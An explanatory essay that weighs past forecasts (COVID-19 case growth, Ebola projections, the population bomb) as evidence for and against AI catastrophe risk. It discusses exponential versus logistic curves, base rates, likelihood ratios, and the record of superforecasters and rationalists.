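# COVID-19, the population bomb, fusion and nuclear forecasts as arguments for and against AI risk

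## How a past forecast becomes an argument about AI

The debate over AI risk is about whether AI more capable than people could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has a record of how such systems turn out, so people on both sides argue from earlier forecasts about other things: the spread of COVID-19, the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968), the missed dates for fusion power, and the physics and politics of nuclear weapons. A *risk proponent* argues that advanced AI poses a serious chance of catastrophe. A *risk skeptic* argues that this chance is very small, or that nobody can estimate it usefully.

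In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate results in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

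### One epidemic, two lessons

In early 2020, COVID-19 cases in many countries doubled every few days while most people went about their lives as usual. People who warn about AI risk conclude that most people do not grasp exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. An article from Oxford's Saïd Business School, written during the Omicron wave, says that leaders are biased towards expecting linear change, so they respond to exponential growth too late and then overshoot. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes the same error about AI as "exponential blindness", and compares those who dismissed early language models to beachgoers who carry on as usual while the sea draws back before a tsunami.

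Others remember the same months differently. In *ok foomer* (2023), the technology writer swyx recalled that the people who lectured everyone else about exponentials stopped commenting once growth slowed, and said nothing when the numbers fell. Exponential curves are real, he wrote, but "they also tap out". John Coogan made a similar complaint in *AI Is Not Covid* in February 2026, when a widely read essay compared AI to the early pandemic. He objected that infections followed a logistic curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit, in this case because there are only eight billion people to infect.

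Neither man is a clear case of a risk skeptic. Swyx was attacking hype, and he granted that acting early against COVID-19 had been the better bet. Coogan accepts that AI is growing exponentially now; he expects a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. But their point about levelling off has become a stock reply to warnings about AI, common enough that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) against it. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, the logistic being the best known.)

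Two general readings of history underlie the two memories of 2020. Alexander, giving the proponents' version, concedes that every exponential ends but argues that it need not end just when someone analyses it, and that people who announce the top tend to do so too soon. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the skeptics' version. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics", all of them mistaken in his view, and asks why people keep believing such stories.

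Lewis even puts COVID-19 on his list. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, and by Lewis's count the disease killed seven million over three years. That is roughly the number of deaths governments reported. Estimates of excess deaths are much higher, and they make the pundit's forecast look more accurate.

### Mechanisms, base rates and feedback

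A bank account can illustrate three terms that help keep such disputes clear. Suppose it holds 600 euros on the first of the month and its owner spends 40 a day, so the money should last fifteen days. This is a *mechanism-based forecast*, since it comes from a causal account of how the process works. Someone who cannot see the balance, but knows that the account ran out before payday in nine of the last twelve months, can put the chance of that happening this month at 75%. This is a *base-rate forecast*, which rests on how often similar cases turned out a given way. The twelve months are the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. If the month is December, it may be wiser to count only Decembers, which could change the answer a great deal, and arithmetic does not settle which set is right.

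A *conditional projection* states what would happen if a condition held, such as "At 40 a day, the money runs out on the 15th." *Feedback* is an effect of a process that speeds up or slows down that process, as when interest on an overdraft deepens the overdraft. *Response feedback* is the change people make because they see a danger or hear a warning of it. Suppose the account's owner reads the projection on the 5th, stops eating out, and has money left on payday. The warning was wrong as a prediction but correct as a conditional projection, and it is probably the reason the money lasted. Much of the disagreement over past forecasts is about whether the forecaster offered a prediction or a conditional projection.

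### Why early data fit both curves

An epidemic has feedback in both directions. Infected people infect others, which speeds growth up, and they also use up the supply of people who can still catch the disease, which slows it down. In purely exponential growth the increase is proportional to the current size N, so that dN/dt = rN, where r is the growth rate. The logistic equation adds one factor:

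dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the limit. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracketed term is almost exactly 1, so the two equations are practically the same. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of K, the inflection point, and then slows towards zero.

Start at 1, with a doubling in each period to begin with, and the values run as follows.

| Periods | No limit | Limit of 1,000,000 | Limit of 1,000 |
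|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | about 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 | about 970 |

After five periods, a process that will level off at a thousand differs by 3% from one that will grow without limit, and no country counted its cases to within 3% in March 2020. Ten periods later, the unlimited process is more than thirty times as large. The slowing term was in the equation from the start, but its effect was at first too small to measure. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) concludes that forecasters can estimate the limit only once the data have stopped following an exponential.

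Noise makes S-curves even harder to forecast. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (April 2020), Constance Crozier generated points from an S-curve she had chosen, added random error, and refitted the curve as each new point came in. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the middle stretch, even with more than forty points. It settled on the correct curve only when the data began to level off. This test was easier than real forecasting because the points did come from an S-curve, and real forecasters have done no better. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) describes a data scientist whose S-curve fitted American COVID-19 cases excellently in April 2020 and then stopped fitting. It also describes a long run of wrong predictions of when world oil production would peak.

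Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, built a model of infection in which people also move into and out of confinement, and fitted it to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. The curve had begun to bend, but the data were compatible with anything from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth at a lower rate. The model gave only a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The earlier bend did not show whether the epidemic would peak, because confinement bends the curve whether or not it is strong enough to stop the spread. Cleaner data would not have removed the uncertainty either. When the researchers generated flawless artificial data from an epidemic that confinement does not control, their method still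 gave a 3% chance that it was under control.

The same problem has arisen in AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Only three of the fifteen models came out after that date, far too few to trust the result, judging by Crozier's experiment. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that models released on the same day as the preprint kept to the exponential trend, and Alexander puts the paper first in his list of premature announcements of a top.

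That is a little hard on Ge and colleagues, who disclaimed any rigorous forecast of their own, called continued exponential growth plausible, and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either alternative. They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which AI ability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and a later one for models trained to reason step by step. Its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026. In such a model, growth continues as long as a new technique takes over when gains from the last one level off. They say that whether another technique is coming is a question for people who know the field.

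Crozier and Alexander largely agree that predicting where a curve will bend requires knowing something about the process besides its past values. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the infection spreads, how soon people recover and how many remain susceptible. When nobody understands the process, Alexander uses a base rate known as Lindy's law, under which a trend will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it has run for seven years, and the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/(7+2), or 22%. He admits that the starting year is somewhat arbitrary and that he is unsure what the underlying statistical assumption means for AI, so the figure is best treated as a default for someone with no better information.

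A limit also has to be low enough to prevent serious harm. In the table, if serious harm begins at 400, a limit of 1,000 does not prevent it. Coogan's ceiling of eight billion people was real, but a disease could do enormous damage long before reaching it.

### When an episode counts as evidence

An episode supports a lesson only if it was likelier under that lesson than under its rival. The measure of this is the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observation if the lesson is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Let the lesson be "people underreact to fast growth" and the rival "people react about as much as they should". With invented probabilities:

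- Officials call the risk low while cases double every few days: 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which favours the lesson.
- Cases eventually stop rising: 1 ÷ 1 = 1, which favours neither.

The ratio multiplies the odds a person started with. Someone who began at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who began at 1 to 20 moves to 1 to 5, or about 17%, and can reasonably remain doubtful.

Much of the argument over COVID-19 fails this test. Every epidemic in a finite population stops growing, so the fact that this one did cannot show whether fast growth tends to stop *before* it does great harm, which is what a risk skeptic needs. The proponents' observation that officials were slow to react in 2020 is better evidence, but only about how people respond to growth. It doesn't show whether AI is growing towards anything dangerous.

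### Arrival, date and catastrophe

Analogies between AI and past forecasts often conflate three claims: that a technology will arrive, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that it will cause a catastrophe. A history of missed deadlines, such as fusion power's, is evidence about dates. A predicted famine that never happened is evidence about catastrophe and has little bearing on whether engineers can build a machine. The dispute over METR's curve is about pace, and both sides could agree on every data point and still disagree about whether capable AI would be dangerous.

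Forecasters disagree more about what would happen after powerful AI arrives than about whether it will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports on an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. If, for illustration, each gave it a 90% chance, then the chance of extinction *given* that powerful AI arrives would be about 3.3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters, and the whole eightfold gap would come from what they expect to happen afterwards. Showing the superforecasters another technology that arrived sooner than people expected would hardly change their estimate of the risk, since they already expect powerful AI to arrive.

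### Choosing episodes after the fact

Alexander lists forecasts that called the end of a trend too early, including repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level out and repeated forecasts that solar power installations would stall. Lewis's list has famine, overpopulation and peak oil. Both men chose their cases knowing how they had ended, and either could have written the other's list. Alexander himself mentions a trend that did level off, the air speed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h.

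Suppose there were forty past forecasts of danger. A writer who wants five vindicated warnings can find them whether twenty came true or only five, and his essay will read the same. Because he would produce the list in either case, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it gives no evidence about which case is true, however striking the stories. To learn anything from the forty, we would have to choose the reference class before looking at the outcomes and then count all of them. Even then, people would dispute whether AI belongs with expert warnings, new technologies or fast-growing trends.

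Counting past false alarms cannot show whether warnings of human extinction deserve belief, because anyone alive to count them will find only warnings that did not come true. Most of Lewis's examples, such as famines and oil shortages, fall well short of extinction, though. These leave survivors to record them, so if a complete count of warnings about dangers of that size found only false alarms, it would be evidence for his side.

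## COVID-19: who saw the pandemic coming in early 2020

People who compare AI to COVID-19 usually mean the weeks from mid-February to mid-March 2020. In February, most Europeans and Americans regarded the disease as a problem for China. A month later, their governments were closing schools and telling them to stay at home. The comparison is most useful if a person could have seen this coming in February, and enough records survive from those weeks to check whether anyone could.

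### The lesson that AI writers draw

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, compares the pandemic to a slow takeoff, in which advanced AI arrives gradually in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal. People would then have time to learn from earlier failures, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argues that the world had all of these chances with COVID-19 and wasted most of them. Health authorities had dealt with SARS, but the new virus could spread from people without symptoms, and the old lessons did not carry over. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most of them neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. As late as March, people were still comparing the virus to flu.

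She expects AI to go the same way, with people who dismiss the risk looking prudent and people who want early action looking panicked. She concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a sudden one. She called the post "fairly speculative" and later added some evidence on the other side. Governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so smaller AI disasters might teach them to react faster too.

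The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser argued more simply in September 2025 that commentary on AI was repeating the errors of early 2020, when anyone could have extrapolated the growth. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, also drew the comparison in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the widely read essay that Coogan was answering. He asks his readers to remember February 2020, when someone stockpiling toilet paper seemed like a crank. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence comes mostly from his own job, where he describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours, and comes back to a finished program that the AI has already tested by clicking through it.

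Shumer writes about work. He warns lawyers, accountants and programmers that AI will soon do most of their jobs, and advises them to practise using it for an hour a day and build up some savings. The version that *Fortune* published never mentions extinction, so a reader could agree with all of it and still be skeptical of AI risk.

### What the case counts showed

In early 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published the number of confirmed cases every day, first in its *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) and then, once the disease was named, in its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). The table uses five of these reports and a WHO briefing, *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Update #16* (2020). Each doubling time is calculated from its own row and the row above.

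| Date | Outside China | Doubling time (days) | Whole world | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 270 | | 31,481 | |
| 13 February | 447 | 8.2 | 46,997 | 10.4 |
| 20 February | 1,073 | 5.5 | 75,748 | 10.2 |
| 23 February | 1,769 | 4.2 | 78,811 | 52 |
| 13 March | 51,633 | 3.9 | 132,624 | 25 |
| 20 March | 152,773 | 4.5 | 234,073 | 8.5 |

From 20 February to 20 March, cases outside China multiplied by 142, doubling about every four days. The world total, which was the figure most people saw, only tripled, doubling about every 18 days.

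In late February 2020, the world total of COVID-19 cases obscured the fast growth outside China because almost all cases were in China, where growth had nearly stopped. On 20 February China had 74,675 of the 75,748 cases, and its count rose by only half a percent that day. In the days that followed, the world total seemed to be levelling off, with a doubling time of more than seven weeks, just as cases elsewhere began to double every four days. The total sped up only in March, when there were enough cases outside China to affect it noticeably. WHO noted on 19 March that the first 100,000 cases had taken over three months and the next 100,000 only 12 days.

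Even the figures from outside China were easy to misread. On 13 February WHO listed six new cases there. A week later it listed 149, but 79 were aboard the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship in Japanese waters, and 53 were in South Korea. The ship accounted for 621 of the 1,073 cases confirmed outside China by then. Someone who set it aside as a special case would have counted only 452.

Confirmed cases also depend on how many people a country tests. Some of the growth in March came from countries finding infections they had missed before, so the true number of infections probably grew more slowly than the count. This was bad news for someone deciding what to do on 20 February, because the epidemic was already larger than it looked.

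There was a strong hint of this in that day's report, which listed Iran for the first time, with two confirmed cases and two deaths. In the same report WHO cited a research group's estimate that the disease killed 0.94% of the people it infected, with a range from 0.37% to 2.9%. At that rate two deaths suggest roughly 200 infections, with a range from 70 to 540. Two deaths are a tiny sample, and patients who die usually caught the disease some weeks before, so the real number could have been even larger. Four weeks later WHO listed 18,407 confirmed cases in Iran, and Italy's count had risen from 3 to 41,035.

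### Forecasts from people who tried

*A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) reports that on 20 February superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have at least 200,000 cases a month later. The world passed that number about a day before the month was up.

The forecast was bad, but a person who understood exponential growth perfectly and applied it to the published numbers would also have expected fewer than 200,000 cases. If China's count stayed near 75,000, the rest of the world had to reach 125,000 for the total to reach 200,000, which meant doubling every 4.2 days for a month. Cases outside China had not been growing that fast. Extending the previous week's growth gives about 115,000 cases worldwide on 20 March, and extending the growth since 7 February gives about 98,000.

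This had changed by 23 February, when WHO reported 1,769 cases outside China. Extending the growth since the 20th gives about 212,000 cases worldwide, close to the actual figure of 234,073. Three days of data are a thin basis for a forecast, and the close match is partly luck. But Schrittwieser's account, in which people refused to extend an obvious trend, fits the last week of February much better than the third week.

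Even on the 20th, the superforecasters' 3% was hard to justify. Suppose a forecaster gave containment an even chance of working and, if it failed, thought any doubling time between three and eight days equally likely. These inputs are invented but not alarmist, and they give a 12% chance of reaching 200,000, four times the superforecasters' figure. The spread had to speed up only modestly for the forecast to fail, and the Iranian deaths were a reason to expect that it would.

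This one forecast should lower trust in superforecasters only slightly. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often the events occur, will see three out of every hundred 3% events happen. Someone who had said 12% would deserve more credit, but one question favors them only by a likelihood ratio of 4. Risk proponents have a reason to bring it up because superforecasters also give very low probabilities of extinction from AI, and it is a small piece of evidence that their low numbers can be too low when a process is growing fast.

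Specialists did not forecast well either, even after the danger had become obvious. In a March survey by Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich, 18 experts expected on average about 20,000 American cases by 29 March, but the count reached 122,653. The WHO reported on 20 March that American cases had risen by 3,355 in a day to 10,442. If they kept growing by the same percentage each day, they would pass 20,000 within two more days.

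The error looks less extraordinary when measured in time. A sixfold error is between two and three doublings, or about a week when cases double every two or three days. The experts knew what was coming but got the timing wrong by several days, which put their forecast off by 100,000 cases. Anyone forecasting fast exponential growth can make the same error, however much they know about viruses.

In April, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to predict four outcomes of the epidemic, and to give a range for each that they were 75% sure would contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about three of the four ranges would contain the answer. The experts did better than the laypeople but were still overconfident, with an average of 1.8 answers falling within their ranges.

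### Whether the rationalists were early

Many people who warn about AI risk belong to the rationalist community or have learned from it. The community is a loose group around the website LessWrong whose members study how to reason under uncertainty. Some members say the community saw COVID-19 coming before almost everyone else. This claim has become part of the debate over AI because it suggests that people who were right about one neglected danger deserve a hearing about another.

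The dates do not support very well the claim that LessWrong saw the pandemic coming before most others did. Shops in several North American cities ran out of face masks in January. A Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January found that 37% of Americans were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. On 2 February, the *New York Times* reported that many leading specialists thought a pandemic was likely. LessWrong's second post about the virus appeared on 5 February, and the site's tone stayed cautious until the second half of the month.

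On 25 February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned the public that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and San Francisco declared a state of emergency. On the 26th, Canada's health minister advised people to store food and medicine. The best-known LessWrong post urging readers to prepare appeared on a blog on the 27th and on LessWrong on the 28th. By then officials had already given the same advice, though many newspapers and most governments had not yet adopted it.

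Posts on a website are an incomplete record of what its readers thought. Some rationalists are said to have chosen whom to be locked down with before any lockdown began, a decision that would leave no public trace. People also tend to remember this kind of story in their own favor. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, which discusses why exponential growth is so hard to picture, Kucharski suggests that people who failed to imagine the growth are also reluctant to remember that they failed. He recommends writing down a prediction and comparing it with what happens.

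The best testimony for the rationalists comes from Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister in early 2020, who has credited them with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. If he is right, they had real influence on a government. But his account does not show that they were ahead of others saying the same, because he could only be convinced by the writers he read. On 14 March, more than two weeks after the LessWrong post, the BBC reported that 229 scientists were still urging the British government to take stronger measures. The government advised people on 16 March to avoid non-essential contact and announced a lockdown on 23 March.

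Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, belonged to the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the rationalists. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2020 that many effective altruists he knew had seen the danger well before other non-experts. But he also said the British government's own scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement in what they were considering, and he thought much of the movement's commentary was overconfident, including some that reached the right conclusion.

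His comparison seems about right for the rationalists too. They were earlier than the columnists who mocked the subject, and roughly level with or slightly behind specialists and public health officials. That is to their credit, but plenty of people who had never heard of LessWrong were buying masks in January, so being early about COVID-19 is not much evidence of who is right about AI.

### Acting on a small chance

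Alexander instead thinks journalists and officials failed because they heard "this probably won't be a disaster" and behaved as if it meant "this won't be a disaster". He thinks predicting the pandemic in mid-February was hard, and says he didn't manage it himself. The superforecasters didn't either, and by his account the stock market reached a record high on 12 February and began to plummet only in mid-March. That account is somewhat unfair to investors, because the S&P 500 lost about 7.5% between 14 and 25 February.

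He illustrates the difference with surveys he had run on a forum about probabilistic reasoning, many of whose members had paid to have their brains frozen after death. Frequent users gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. The people who signed up were, if anything, less optimistic, but they thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the money. In the same way, a journalist whose experts put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10% already had enough for a frightening headline.

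Alexander's favourite example is the reporter Kelsey Piper. She wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but still possible, and advised buying essential food and supplies. Her prediction was wrong but her advice was right, and Alexander argues that someone who handles uncertainty this well hardly needs to predict correctly.

The reasoning can be put as a rule. Let p be the chance of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss that precautions would prevent, and C their cost. Precautions are worth taking when

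p × s × L > C

If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the precautions against it, and acting early would prevent half of the disaster's harm, the precautions are worth taking whenever p is above 2%. With these invented numbers, even the superforecasters' 3% would justify acting in February. Alexander's argument is persuasive for COVID-19 because the early measures, such as buying masks and expanding testing, were cheap enough to be worth taking across a wide range of probabilities.

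His title still claims too much. He asks journalists whether they would really have given a probability below 10%, but the superforecasters gave 3%, though on a narrower question. That forecast was poor, and it might have persuaded somebody facing more expensive precautions to wait. He has no record of the probabilities that the far-sighted people he lists held in February, so he is guessing when he suggests that they were no more pessimistic than the experts, only better at acting on the same numbers.

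The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare for COVID-19 in February 2020, is a harder case. Alexander found that she had given a very similar warning about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of that year. About 30,000 people caught Ebola. He refuses to call this a failed prediction, because she was saying what might happen and because warnings like hers may have helped contain the disease.

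This is fair to Tufekci, but a risk skeptic will rightly object that a writer who warns about every outbreak will be correct about the one that becomes a pandemic. If her other warnings never count against her, nobody could tell from her record whether she warns too often. The remedy is to attach a probability to each warning and compare many of them with what happened, but two epidemics are too few for that comparison.

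Applied to AI, the rule shifts the disagreement to how large the risk is and where to set the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. With a threshold of 2%, the first group should act and the second should not, and neither would be making the mistake that Alexander describes. A proponent can reply that the threshold should be far lower because extinction is a far larger loss than any pandemic. But the cost of serious restrictions on AI is also in dispute, and may be much higher than the cost of stockpiling masks.

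### Replies to the comparison

Coogan's point about the logistic curve is correct for the pandemic as a whole, but it is irrelevant to the month Shumer had in mind. On 20 March, confirmed cases outside China amounted to about 0.002% of the world's population, so a shortage of people left to infect was not yet slowing the spread.

Coogan's less mathematical objection is better. Anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everyone at once, but AI that writes software will affect people unevenly and at different times. He considers his own friends' work and concludes that patients still want a human surgeon to operate on them, and that parents won't leave their children with a robot anytime soon. If he is right, most people will see AI change other people's jobs before it changes theirs, so they will have some warning. This is a good answer to Shumer, who told everyone with a desk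 job to start preparing now. It is a weaker answer to people who warn of an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also harm people whose jobs AI had not changed.

In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), both of the Abundance Institute, respond to Shumer's tone more than his evidence. They accept that AI can now do long and complex tasks at record speed. But they argue that opening with a disease that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a technology that could help them. They would have preferred a list of ways to spread AI's benefits, such as tax credits for training workers to use it.

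They also find a contradiction in Shumer's essay, in which he laments that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future while showing that anyone can now build an app by describing it. The two claims are compatible, because millions of people can use a product whose capabilities a few companies determine. They say almost nothing about the weakest part of his case, which is whether his four-hour absences are typical of other people's work. Their own evidence, like his, is a series of stories about people AI has helped.

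They write that the panicked behaviour of 2020 was not "properly calibrated" even for a pandemic. They offer no support for this, but a society can wait too long and then do too much, a lesson that proponents tend to leave out. People who remember school closures more vividly than February's complacency will take 2020 as a warning against overreaction.

### Weeks and years

The record supports the claim that when a harmful process doubles every few days, forecasts for the next few weeks should give a good deal of weight to continued growth. Official totals can hide that growth for a while. In the last week of February, people who followed cases outside China had better information than people who followed the world total. They also found out quickly whether they were right, because a new count came out every day.

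The same method fails over longer periods. If confirmed cases had kept doubling every four days from 20 March, everyone on Earth would have had a confirmed infection before the end of May. Long before then, the epidemic depended on government orders and people's behavior, and later on vaccines and new variants, none of which anyone could have predicted from the case curve in March.

Most forecasts about AI are longer-range. COVID-19 cases outside China doubled a little over seven times in one month. At METR's seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, seven doublings take about four years, or two years at twice that pace. A limit built into a process, such as the number of people left to infect, takes effect after a certain number of doublings, however long those last, whereas human reactions take a certain amount of calendar time. Most governments needed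 about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, to take strong action against COVID-19. In that time, a process that doubles every four days grows more than 30,000-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows by about a fifth.

This weakens Krakovna's analogy but does not refute it. On a trend like METR's, governments would lose little by acting two months late. But they might act much later than that, because deaths in northern Italy forced a decision in 2020, and AI may produce no such moment before the damage is done. A slow response to an outbreak is also an imperfect guide to how well governments would regulate a technology, because it is possible to prevent people from building a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody could prevent the virus once it was spreading.

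Her evidence from before 2020 best fits a horizon of years. Experts had long warned that another coronavirus outbreak was likely, but most governments did not stockpile medical supplies, although doing so was cheap and they had years to do it. Misunderstanding exponential growth cannot explain that failure, because no outbreak was growing yet. Governments neglected a danger that specialists broadly accepted. Specialists disagree about the danger from AI, so governments can more easily excuse waiting, and they have a better reason to wait if the skeptics are right.

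## Epidemic projections and the response they left out

Epidemiologists have a causal model of how a disease spreads, so they can do more than extend a case curve. But the most alarming projections for Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 assumed no new response to the disease. Both outcomes fell well short of the headline figures. AI risk skeptics conclude that alarming models leave out the ways people adapt, while proponents reply that people adapted because they had been warned.

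### The standard model, with and without a response

The standard model divides a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible and can still catch the disease, I people are infected and can pass it on, and R people have recovered or died and can do neither. Three equations describe how people move between the groups:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. The ratio β/γ is the *basic reproduction number*, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. As the disease spreads, that average falls in proportion to S/N, the fraction of people still susceptible. Infections rise while it is above 1 and decline once it is below 1.

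With a reproduction number of 2.5, the number of people infected peaks when 40% of the population is still susceptible (1 ÷ 2.5) and 60% has caught the disease. Those infected at the peak go on infecting others as the numbers fall, and by the end 89% of the population has had the disease. This calculation keeps the transmission rate, β, constant, so it assumes that people keep meeting each other as usual even as their neighbours die.

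Now let them react. Take a city of a million people, 100 of them infected, where each infection lasts a week and kills 1% of patients two weeks after they catch it. Suppose people cut their contacts to a fraction c of normal, depending on the number of deaths D in the previous week:

c = 1/(1 + D/100)

At 100 deaths a week, people in the model halve their contacts. The number of new infections each week is S × (1 − e^(−2.5cI/N)), where S is the number of people still susceptible, c is contacts as a fraction of their normal level, I is the previous week's infections, and N is the population. The rule for c is invented, but any rule under which people grow more careful as deaths rise gives similar results.

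| Week | New infections, contacts normal | Contacts, if people react | New infections, if people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,900 | 98% | 3,700 |
| 6 | 23,300 | 87% | 18,400 |
| 8 | 115,200 | 53% | 38,900 |
| 10 | 231,600 | 24% | 15,400 |
| 13 | 20,900 | 39% | 2,900 |
| 15 | 1,600 | 74% | 5,600 |

In week 4 the two paths are almost the same, but by week 10 one is fifteen times as high as the other. After fifteen weeks 89% of the city has caught the disease on the first path and 17% on the second, although no government gave an order and no forecaster issued a warning. On the second path, infections rise again from week 14 because people go back to seeing each other as deaths fall.

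How many people catch the disease depends heavily on how soon they see the harm. If patients died four weeks after infection instead of two, and everything else stayed the same, 47% of the city would have caught the disease by week 15. People would react just as strongly, but only after two more weeks of nearly unchecked growth.

### Ebola in West Africa

The projection of a million Ebola cases that Tufekci quoted in 2014 came from a spreadsheet model that Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues described in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They added an incubation stage to the standard epidemic model and divided patients into those in a treatment unit, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. They fitted the model to cases reported up to late August and projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about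 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior".

The figure of 1.4 million comes from multiplying the projected number of reported cases by 2.5, because many cases went unreported. The CDC's modellers found this multiplier by calculating how many hospital beds the reported cases should have filled on 28 August and comparing that with experts' estimates of how many beds Ebola patients were actually using. The larger figure therefore depends on expert opinion about a single day, carried forward almost five months. That many cases would have been about 13% of the two countries' population, too few for a shortage of susceptible people to have slowed the spread much.

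This was a conditional projection, and Meltzer and colleagues were fairly careful with it. They left the 1.4 million out of their abstract, suggested that three months might be a more suitable limit for such extrapolation, and wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as promised help arrived. In another scenario they ran, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January.

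The whole epidemic, which also affected Guinea, produced a little over 28,000 recorded cases. Projected reported cases are a fairer comparison for that count than the 1.4 million figure people often use, which was corrected for under-reporting. The figures come from *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) and CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

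| Country and date | Projected with no new response | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The model erred in both directions, so it was not simply alarmist. Its December projection for Liberia was 28 times too high. Its projection for Sierra Leone, which also assumed that nothing would change, was too low, even though foreign aid and local efforts were under way by then.

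### What slowed the outbreak

Liberia's weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the CDC published its projection on 26 September, so the publication did not start the decline.

Ebola spreads through contact with the bodily fluids of the sick and the dead, so changes in care and burial can greatly affect transmission. According to *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*, estimates of the reproduction number in this epidemic range from 1.2 to 2.2. Stopping growth takes a 17% cut in transmission at the low end of that range and a 55% cut at the high end. Among people exposed to the disease at funerals, the share who said they had touched the corpse fell significantly after October 2014.

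The most detailed reconstruction is of Lofa County, where Liberia's first cases appeared. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* (Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues, 2017) found that transmission there began to decline in early August, as the local treatment centre expanded from 10 beds in June to about 100. Over the outbreak, the share of patients who sought care roughly doubled, and isolating patients cut the number of people each infected by about 62%. Health workers were also holding meetings in the villages. The paper concluded that both the beds and people's willingness to use them helped end the outbreak.

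For Liberia as a whole, Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units and safer care in the community prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. They did not observe the share of patients in each kind of care but adjusted it until the model matched the reported cases, so the fit cannot confirm that isolation caused the decline. Without these measures, their model gave about 15,300 cases by the end of October, a third fewer than the 23,000 that the original projection implied. Liberia's epidemic was therefore already on a lower path than projected before the period they studied.

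Some of the error probably had little to do with anyone's response. The standard model assumes that everyone is equally likely to mix with everyone else, but Ebola patients mostly infected relatives and the people who nursed or buried them. Many local outbreaks slowed after a few rounds of infection, including some in places that large-scale aid had not yet reached. Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 modelling studies from the epidemic and found that most forecasts were much too high.

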